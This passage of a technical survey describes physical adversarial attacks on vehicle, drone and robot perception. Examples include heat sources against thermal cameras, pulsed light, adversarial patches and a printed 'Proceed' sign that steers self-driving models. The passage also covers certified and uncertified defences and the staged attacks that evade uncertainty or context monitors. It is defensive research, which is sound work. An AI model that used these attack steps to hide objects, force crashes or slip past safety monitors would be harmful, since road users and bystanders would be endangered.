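One attack exploits how a thermal camera reduces thousands of raw heat values to 256 shades of grey. The software normally gives more shades to the temperatures that fill most of the scene, but a strong heat source in a varied scene can make the conversion nearly linear. In a purely linear conversion of 20 to 40 °C, a person 10 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by 128 shades. If the range extends to 240 °C, the difference shrinks to about 12.

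The researchers mounted the cameras on a car and, starting 50 metres away, drove at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the heater. They ran three detectors on the images: YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, all adapted to thermal images.

| Camera | Pedestrian missed at 40 km/h |
|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% for all three detectors |
| InfiRay T2S | 100% for both YOLO detectors, 93% for Faster R-CNN |
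| FPV XK-C130 | 43% to 78%, depending on the detector |

The Boson result is the most informative for ensembles because all three detectors missed the pedestrian in every frame, and so they always agreed about the pedestrian. An alarm that compared their final lists of objects would not have flagged the pedestrian at any point in the approach. The scores of the candidates they discarded may still have differed, and *The Heat is On* does not report testing an uncertainty monitor.

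A second attack exploits the correction these cameras make every few minutes for temperature drift. Bhupathiraju and colleagues held a heat source in front of the camera before a correction, and a false shape appeared in the image afterwards. At night, five seconds of exposure from half a metre away was enough to produce the shape on the T2S. About 25 seconds after the correction, the detectors reported a pedestrian in every frame. In drives of 500 metres at 40 km/h, false detections occurred in at least 91.8% of cases with the T2S and at least 55.1% with the Boson.

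A third attack, which uses reflections inside the lens to create a false pedestrian, worked less reliably in motion. On a ground robot moving at 2.5 km/h, it succeeded in 76% of cases with Faster R-CNN and in less than 30% with either YOLO detector. All these tests used commercial cameras, but the researchers supplied the detectors, so the results do not show how a manufacturer's complete system would behave.

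### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to show bright and dark areas in one picture. They often take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, which works only if the lighting stays steady. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed lamp at eight cameras so that some exposures received much more light than others.

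The effect varied between products. Pulsed light made 50.0% of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and 33.7% of a Wyze security camera's frames at least 80% darker than steady light did. Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in parts of the scene. Merging exposures may not explain all of the damage, because the pulses also darkened 27% of the frames from a camera that took single exposures by at least half.

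The Wyze camera is the only product in these tests whose built-in check visibly responded to an attack. It turned on its spotlight or infrared lamp, its normal reaction to poor visibility, in all ten trials with the pulsed lamp, but in none of the ten with steady light or the ten with irregular flashing. This check is not an uncertainty monitor, but its response shows that the camera's software registered the attack.

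Domeke and colleagues also tested the comma 3X, a commercial device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car with the lamp three metres in front of the camera. The screen showed a green planned path when the road was clear and a red blocked path when an object was ahead, but it showed neither under the pulsed light. In the recorded video, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of the frames, while a pedestrian became brighter and the lamp added glare.

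The missing path could mean that perception failed or that the software recognised the bad image and withdrew its plan. Domeke and colleagues recorded only the display, so they don't attribute the change to a particular component. The car never moved, and other results suggest the attack would be hard to use on a road. In simulation, the effect was weak in daylight and fell sharply beyond about ten metres, which a car at 40 km/h covers in 0.9 seconds.

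### Tape on sensors and a wrapped car

Other attacks only require covering a sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a "perspective-shift" attack that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026. The attacker sticks a special tape over a vehicle's lidar or camera. The attacker must touch the vehicle, but both sensors are accessible from outside, and the tape stays in place while the vehicle drives. Laskov gives no success rates, so the danger to a moving vehicle is hard to judge from this account.

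A covering can also go on the object in a camera's view. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a patterned vinyl wrap past a camera made by Flock, whose products read licence plates and identify vehicles by features such as make and colour. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports Swearingen's account that the camera recorded the vehicle but did not classify it as a car. He had run about 31 million tests while developing the pattern, but the drive at the Def Con hacking conference was a single demonstration.

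The Flock result is a hiding attack on a commercial product, so the detector may have produced no bounding box to give an uncertainty score. The camera was stationary and controlled no machine, so the demonstration is weak evidence of whether a car would brake for the wrapped Toyota.

### Drones that fly too close

The clearest example of an attack changing how a commercial product moves involves drones that follow a person. These drones keep the bounding box around the person at a constant size in the camera image. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, because a smaller box normally means the person has moved away.

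In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes a drone's tracker draw the box around its target too small. If the drone is following from ten metres away and the pattern halves the height of the box, the drone has to move in to five metres to restore the original size. As long as the pattern keeps shrinking the box, the drone keeps approaching. Xie and colleagues optimised the pattern for a range of distances so that it would keep working during the approach.

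The researchers first tested the umbrella on a drone they had built themselves, whose tracker they knew. Every attempt pulled the drone close enough to be captured, attacked through its sensors or crashed. They then used the umbrella on three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without access to the drones' software. These demonstrations ended in capture or a crash.

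FlyTrap is more relevant to monitors than most physical attacks because Xie and colleagues designed it to pass checks for inconsistencies across space and time. The trackers they describe propose several boxes, each with a confidence score, and use the one with the highest score. To control such a tracker, the attack has to make a wrong box score higher than all the others. That box could still score too low to pass a fixed threshold, and the commercial drones' scores were not visible from outside.

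### Robot arms and policies that follow instructions

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. An attack on the policy can cause a physical failure without a recognisable perception error, because the policy does not have to produce a list of objects.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch on a commercial industrial arm, the ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro, controlled by a research model, OpenVLA-7B. The researchers placed the patch, 18 centimetres square, in the workspace facing the overhead camera. Over 50 trials per condition, the patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These figures measure completed tasks, so they do not show whether a failure detector would have stopped the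 arm.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested more policies, mostly in simulation. They optimised a patch on FastWAM, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, then used the same patch on four other policies. The table shows the share of simulated tasks completed with no patch, a patch of random colours, and one of their two optimised patches.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
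|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π₀ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

The random patch alone caused about half of the damage to FastWAM, so comparing only the first and last columns would overstate the effect of the optimisation. The patch was also much more effective under an object that the robot had to handle than elsewhere on the table.

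In tasks with two objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch under the second one. The robot then succeeded in only 7 of 300 attempts, but in 90% of the failures it still handled the first object correctly. A failure detector based on early progress would have found nothing wrong in those cases. They report that printed versions of the patch also disrupted a real robot.

They do not describe running a failure detector during the attacks. Their objective could make the patch easier to detect, because it maximises the change in the policy's internal activity just before the policy produces a movement. A monitor that compared this activity with normal operation might detect the change, unless the attacker added a term to the objective to limit it.

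The targeted attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) optimises natural-looking patches that steer a policy towards an action the attacker has chosen. If the policy outputs that action consistently, a detector that looks for erratic movement may miss the attack.

Some attacks need no optimised texture. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes printed signs whose text misleads models that can read. In one test, a sign reading "Proceed" could direct a self-driving model through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The experiments used simulations and a miniature robotic car. Such a sign may cause little perceptual uncertainty, because the model reads the word correctly and errs only in treating it as an instruction.

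### What the tests recorded

The table sorts the main recent tests by the four questions. "Own software" means that the researchers chose or built the perception software themselves.

| Test | Commercial product? | Moving? | Behaviour changed? | Uncertainty or alarm recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues | Yes, four cars | Yes, 5 mph | Dashboard display only | No |
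| Pattern for stereo cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Cameras only | Driving test; 40 km/h only in simulation | Emergency braking in a driving framework | Similarity scores used in a proposed defence |
| Heat near thermal cameras, Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Cameras only; own software | Yes, 40 km/h | Not tested | Missed and false detections, no monitor |
| Pulsed light on comma 3X, Domeke and colleagues | Yes | No | Path vanished from the display | No |
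| Pulsed light on Wyze camera, Domeke and colleagues | Yes | No | Lamp turned on | Low-visibility response in 10 of 10 trials |
| Wrapped Toyota, Carscoops | Yes, Flock camera | Car moved, camera did not | Car not classified | No |
| Umbrella for drones, Xie and colleagues | Yes, three drones | Yes, in flight | Capture or crash | No score from the commercial drones |
| Patch for a robot arm, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Arm only; own software | Yes | Failed tasks | Task success only |

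None of these results includes a low uncertainty score from a commercial vehicle or drone during a successful attack. Researchers can read uncertainty scores from detectors they run themselves, such as the ensemble in *AdROD*, but those scores do not show how uncertain the detector in a production car is.

Because the software is closed, it is hard to tell from outside whether an attack has beaten the uncertainty monitor as well as the detector. When a patched stop sign doesn't appear on the dashboard, the detector may have missed it completely, which means the attack also got past the monitor. The detector may instead have found the sign with high uncertainty, and a monitor then rejected the detection as it was designed to. Wang and colleagues would have counted both as successful attacks, because the sign is missing from the driver's display either way.

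The car's behaviour is only partial evidence of whether its uncertainty monitor raised an alarm. If the car slows down or asks the driver to take over, an alarm is a plausible explanation, but the planner may have responded to something else. If it drives on, the monitor may not have raised an alarm, or the car may have no such monitor. Testers also can't calculate a joint success rate without knowing the monitor's threshold and false alarm rate, and a software update can change both.

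A manufacturer could settle the question by recording the uncertainty score, threshold and alarm state in each frame as the vehicle approaches the adversarial print, then repeating the drive with an ordinary print of the same size. Independent researchers could do the same with OpenPilot, because its code is public. They could repeat the comma 3X test and log what the software computed when the path vanished from the screen.

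### Misuse outside research

The cases above are all tests or demonstrations by researchers, and none involved malicious use on a public road. Swearingen's wrap comes closest to everyday use, but it targets surveillance, not vehicle safety. Carscoops also mentions a clear sticker, shown by the journalist Benn Jordan, that confuses plate-reading software but leaves the licence plate readable to people.

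A real attack could be difficult to recognise, because a car that brakes for a false obstacle or drives past a stop sign behaves the same way whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the stereo research, points out that the depth errors can also occur naturally, for example with the regular stripes of a fence. A projected pattern or a pulse of light leaves no evidence at the scene, though a printed patch might. A thermal camera can show a false pedestrian minutes after the heat source has gone. Investigators would need the stored sensor data to identify such an attack. They would also need the monitor's scores from the same moments to find out whether the monitor failed.

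## Choosing protection when the uncertainty score may be under attack

If an adaptive attack can stop an uncertainty monitor from raising an alarm, the vehicle needs another protection that the attack does not affect. A designer can add an attack detector, a certified defence against patches, a check that uses other information, or a more conservative fallback. Each depends on an assumption about the attacker and reduces accuracy, adds computing time or causes needless stops.

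### The limit on detecting attacks

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that noticing that someone has altered an image is not much easier than classifying the altered image correctly, if computing time doesn't matter. The proof starts with a detector that is robust up to a distance ε, meaning that it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε of it. A classifier with an uncertainty monitor counts as a detector here, because the monitor's alarm serves as the rejection.

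From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the image for a version that the detector accepts, and output the label of that version.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a stop sign by at most ε/2. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the original photograph is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the attacked image, and therefore at most ε from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the answer is "stop sign". Error-correcting codes rely on the same argument, which is why a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

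The search would take far too long on a real network. Tramèr still considers the result useful because the construction needs no extra training data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than by computing power. If a detector's published results imply a classifier far better than any known, they probably overstate how well the detector works.

The check subtracts a detector's published false alarm rate, missed-attack rate and error rate on ordinary images from 100%. The result is a lower bound on the accuracy the paper implicitly claims. One CIFAR-10 detector had a false alarm rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of ordinary images, so its lower bound was 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half the attack distance.

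Twelve of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr examined implied a record-breaking classifier. One was Feinman and colleagues' dropout uncertainty detector, with an implied accuracy of at least 43% against a record of 36%. Passing the check proves little, because adaptive attacks completely broke the detector from *The Odds are Odd*, whose implied accuracy of 66% was below the record of 79%.

The theorem does not apply directly to patches, so a strong guarantee against them remains possible in principle. The theorem requires a measure of distance in which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Patch size is not such a measure, because two small patches in opposite corners don't form one patch of twice the size.

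### Certified defences against one patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can defeat it on certain inputs, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, presented the first such defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It can raise an alarm about an object that has no box:

1. An ordinary object detector reports its boxes.
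2. A second network, adapted from a provably robust image classifier, marks the areas of the image that probably contain objects.
3. The software compares the two. If a cluster of marks has no matching box, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it passes on the boxes from step 1.

The proof depends on the second network, in which each feature responds to only a small window of the image. If the windows are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can corrupt at most

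(p + r − 1) / s

features along each axis, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch, 33-pixel windows and a spacing of 8, the limit is 8 features. The network then clips or masks extreme features so that a few corrupted ones can't outweigh the rest.

For every certified object, DetectorGuard either detects at least part of the object or raises an alarm. It assumes a single patch of limited size and does not guarantee the object's label.

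Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, try to recover the hidden object instead of raising an alarm:

1. The software places 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the software covers first one part and then the other, which produces 120 partly covered images.
2. An ordinary detector processes the original image and all 120 covered ones.
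3. The software discards a box from a covered image if more than 60% of it lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
4. It merges the remaining boxes where they overlap and adds them to the output.

Wherever the patch is, some of the covered images don't show it. The defence works if the detector can recognise enough of the object in one of those images.

An attacker could still use the patch to create a decoy box in the original image, so that step 3 discards the genuine box. The certificate takes this into account. Let b be a box found on an image without the patch, g the object's true box, and τ the 60% threshold. Any decoy that removes b must cover more than the following share of the object:

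(τ · area of b − area of b outside g) / area of g

Suppose the object has an area of 100 and the genuine box has an area of 50, of which 5 lies outside the object. The decoy must then cover more than (0.6 × 50 − 5)/100, or 25%, of the object, so the output still contains a box of the right class over part of it. Xiang and colleagues normally certify an object if this share is above zero for every patch position they allow.

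The table shows the share of objects certified against a square patch that covers 1% of the image. Both defences use the YOLOR detector, and in both cases the certification doesn't cover the object's label. When it does, ObjectSeeker's figures are about three percentage points lower.

| Patch position | DetectorGuard, Pascal VOC | ObjectSeeker, Pascal VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
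|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 61.9% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 49.8% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

On a road, the last row matters most, because an attacker would usually stick the patch on the sign or wear it. ObjectSeeker offers no guarantee there for about four objects in five, though those objects may still be hard to hide. Enlarging the patch to 10% of the image barely changes ObjectSeeker's results for patches beside the object but lowers them for patches on it. When Xiang and colleagues tried two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 images, they could certify only 5.1% of objects with patches on them.

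The certification procedure also requires the object's true location. So engineers can use it to compare designs on labelled images, but a moving vehicle can't use it to check whether the pedestrian ahead is one of the certified objects.

DetectorGuard roughly doubles the computation. With YOLOR, it raised false alarms on 2.4% of COCO images and 5.2% of Pascal VOC images. At ten frames a second, even the lower rate would produce about 14 false alarms a minute. ObjectSeeker raises no alarms and lowers average precision by only about one point, but it is slow. *AdROD* reports that ObjectSeeker took 96.6 times as long as the base detector. On a computer where the base detector runs at 66.9 frames a second, one frame would take about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) also measured at least two seconds per image. Xiang and colleagues reached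 25 frames a second with eight graphics processors and further optimisation.

An attacker can also use an attack that the proof does not cover. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the whole scene with an adversarial texture, which no mask can remove. In simulation, the share of people detected fell by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 with ObjectSeeker.

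Newer certificates cover more cases, but mainly for classifiers. A common method masks different parts of an image and warns if the predicted labels disagree. Earlier forms of this method could not certify an image that the network misclassified, or one whose masked copies received different labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to both cases with a method called HiCert. HiCert could protect a network that reads a traffic sign once a detector has found it, but it would not reveal a sign that the detector missed. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

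### Removing patches without a proof

Uncertified defences often perform better than certified ones in ordinary tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares both kinds under an attack that places one patch in the image. Average precision for detecting people was 32 with undefended YOLOv3, about 69 with either certified defence, and about 87 with either of two uncertified defences, PAD and NutNet.

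However, that attack was not adapted to the defences. PAD largely withstood adaptive attacks too, and DIFFender resisted them better than NutNet, which also uses a generative model. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image and DIFFender about 12, so neither could run in a moving vehicle. PAD also mistook people for patches in photographs of real scenes. According to the benchmark, PAD and DIFFender resist attacks because their gradients are hard to optimise through. Such resistance can disappear when someone builds a better attack, as happened with earlier defences.

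Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, look for properties that a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the network. An attacker who suppresses these properties also weakens the patch. This is a better reason to trust a defence than a gradient that attackers find hard to use, though both defences were less effective than PAD or NutNet against ordinary attacks.

### Checks on the scene, other sensors and motion

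An attack on one object can make it inconsistent with the rest of the scene. For example, if a patch turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign, the new sign may look out of place at a junction. SCEME detects such inconsistencies by describing how each detected region relates to the other objects and the background. For each class, a small network learns to reconstruct normal descriptions, and a large reconstruction error for the predicted class triggers an alarm. When attackers didn't account for the defense, SCEME gave the attacked region a higher error than the unattacked one in more than 95% of random pairings, across various attacks.

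Yin, Li and colleagues, in *ADC*, beat this check with an attack presented in 2022. They could not simply add the reconstruction error to the attack's objective, because the relevant network changes with the predicted class and gradients could not pass from it back to the detector. They worked in three stages instead:

1. Change the image until the detector reports the wrong class.
2. Leave the image alone and adjust the scene descriptions until the check accepts them.
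3. Change the image again until it produces both the wrong class and the adjusted descriptions.

In most cases, the attack fooled the detector more than 85% of the time and evaded the check more than 80% of the time. If the rates were exactly 85% and 80% over the same attempts, the attack would have done both in 65% to 80% of them. These attacks altered pixels across the whole image, which is easier than getting the same effect with a printed patch. The result still shows that a context check is not independent evidence, because it uses the same image as the detector.

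A second sensor can provide such evidence. A flat print changes a pedestrian's colours but hardly affects their shape, so lidar should still detect them. The designer must pay for the sensor and decide what the vehicle should do when the sensors disagree in ordinary traffic, for instance over a cloud of steam.

An attacker can respond to a second sensor by changing the object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar reflections. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Cao and colleagues of physical objects meant to be invisible to both camera and lidar. A second sensor therefore helps most against attackers who can only print a pattern.

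Motion can also reveal an attack, as when a tracked object suddenly disappears, but the designer must decide how long to wait before responding. In AdROD's road tests, activating the extra detectors after one missed frame instead of three lowered the attack success rate from 5.8% to 3.3%, but it also meant that they ran almost every time an object was momentarily lost.

### When the monitor's own measurements are false

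Runtime assurance combines a monitor with a fallback controller. An unverified controller operates the machine, and a simple, verified one takes over when the monitor detects that the machine is approaching a dangerous state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies what happens when an attacker can falsify some of the monitor's measurements. The analysis uses a linear model of a mobile phone network, so it applies to vehicles only by analogy.

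Suppose the attacker controls q measurement channels and the measurements are noise-free. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting normal operation only if the safety-relevant state can still be determined from the channels left after removing any 2q of them.

Sensors that all measure the distance to the car ahead illustrate the factor of two. With three sensors and one false reading, the two correct readings agree and outvote the third. With two sensors, one may report 50 metres and the other 10, and no software can determine which is false. The monitor may allow a collision if it uses the larger distance, but using the smaller one lets the attacker make the vehicle brake on an empty road.

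The best monitor in Al-Eryani's analysis switches to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the measurements is unsafe. In one simulation, where the system was safe while its deviation from normal stayed below 1, this monitor kept the deviation to 0.58. A monitor that accepted whichever explanation suited the attacker never switched, and the deviation reached 52.9. But even with the best monitor, an attacker who can push the system towards the limit can trigger the fallback at will.

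Measurements that the attacker can't influence help considerably. In Al-Eryani's model, three such measurements raised the number of falsified channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. The vehicle computes its uncertainty score from the same camera image as the detection, so the attacker can influence it too. Encrypting or authenticating the camera's data would not help, because the camera records a printed patch accurately.

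Ganiuly and colleagues tested what false lidar detections do to two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for cruise control. They inserted the errors an attack would cause into a driving simulator's list of detected objects, without simulating the attacks themselves. When the car ahead disappeared from that list for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The braking controller braked too late because it treated the car as a new object when it reappeared. An invented obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs, and in most of these cases the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

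Two safeguards helped:

- **Waiting for three frames.** Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%.
- **Slowing down.** Reducing speed when detections became unstable cut the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened average travel time by 6.8%.

Ganiuly and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the safeguards. Such an attacker could keep a false obstacle visible for more than three frames, or hide a real obstacle from the start so that the detections never become unstable and the vehicle does not slow down.

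### How caution lets an attacker force stops

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer attacks, but it also makes the vehicle easier for an attacker to stop. Suppose the uncertainty score is normally at most 0.2 and the alarm threshold is 0.5. An underconfidence attack must raise the score by at least 0.3 to force a stop. If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.25, an increase of just over 0.05 can be enough.

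An attacker may not need an underconfidence attack to stop a vehicle. A poorly made patch that fails to hide a stop sign may still make an ensemble's members disagree, triggering an alarm that stops the vehicle. The defence then causes a different harm from the one it prevents. In simulations by Ganiuly and colleagues, 38.7% of the runs with false braking left a gap of less than 1.2 seconds between vehicles, which increases the risk of a rear-end collision.

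A graded response limits the damage an attacker can do. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 6 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. Slowing to 30 km/h after a first alarm therefore provides much of the safety of stopping, while an attacker who triggers the alarm causes only a delay. The car can then stop if a second source confirms the danger. Slowing to 30 km/h is less suitable on a motorway, where driving at that speed is itself dangerous.

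### Combining the protections

The table compares the main options, including two from earlier parts of the discussion: adversarial training and randomised ensembles.

| Protection | Main assumption | Main cost | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | One patch of limited size | Double the computation, false alarms | Proven for certified objects only |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch of limited size | About 97 times the run time | Proven for certified objects only; a full-scene texture falls outside the proof |
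| Scene context check | The attack disturbs the scene | Extra networks | Evaded in over 80% of attempts in most cases |
| Second sensor | The attack reaches only one sensor | Hardware, disagreements in normal traffic | Joint attacks on camera and lidar exist |
| Randomised ensemble | The attacker can't predict the random draws | 5.4 frames a second instead of 66.9 | 25.7% attack success, possibly an underestimate |
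| Adversarial training | The attack resembles those used in training | Less confident predictions | Steadier entropy, but weak on unfamiliar images |
| Slowing down when detections are unstable | The attack causes instability | 6.8% longer travel time | Not tested |

In an invented example of adding a second sensor, an attack makes the camera's detector miss an object in 70% of frames. The uncertainty monitor, which also examines candidates that the detector discards, flags 60% of these misses if the attack targets only the detector and 5% if the attack is adaptive and targets the monitor too. A lidar check flags 80% of the misses in either case, independently of the monitor. The table gives the share of all attacked frames in which the detector misses the object and the vehicle raises no alarm.

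| Alarm rule | Unaware attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | 28% | 66.5% |
| Monitor or lidar | 5.6% | 13.3% |
| Monitor and lidar must agree | 36.4% | 67.2% |

With the monitor alone, for example, the adaptive attack leaves 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% of frames without an alarm. Adding the lidar multiplies this by 0.20, reducing it to 13.3%. Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the attacker would then need to suppress only one of them. If either check can raise the alarm, two checks with false alarm rates of 1% each can produce a combined rate of up to 2%.

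The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, which is unlikely. Suppose the lidar still flags 80% of the misses, but its failures may coincide with the monitor's. In the worst case, the monitor also fails to flag every miss that the lidar doesn't flag, and 14% of frames are dangerous under either attack. In the best case, the figure is zero for the unaware attack and 10.5% for the adaptive one. The range is narrow for the adaptive attack because the lidar provides nearly all the protection.

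The bigger danger is that the attacker can change the lidar's 80% detection rate. That rate may be an average of 100% in clear weather and 60% in heavy rain. If the other rates stay the same and the checks fail independently, an attacker who waits for rain raises the share of dangerous frames from 13.3% to 26.6%. If the attacker also shapes the object so that the lidar flags only 10% of the misses, the share rises to 59.9%, almost as high as without the lidar. The evaluator should therefore aim one attack at both sensors, under the conditions that best suit the attacker, and count the frames in which the detector misses the object and no check raises an alarm.
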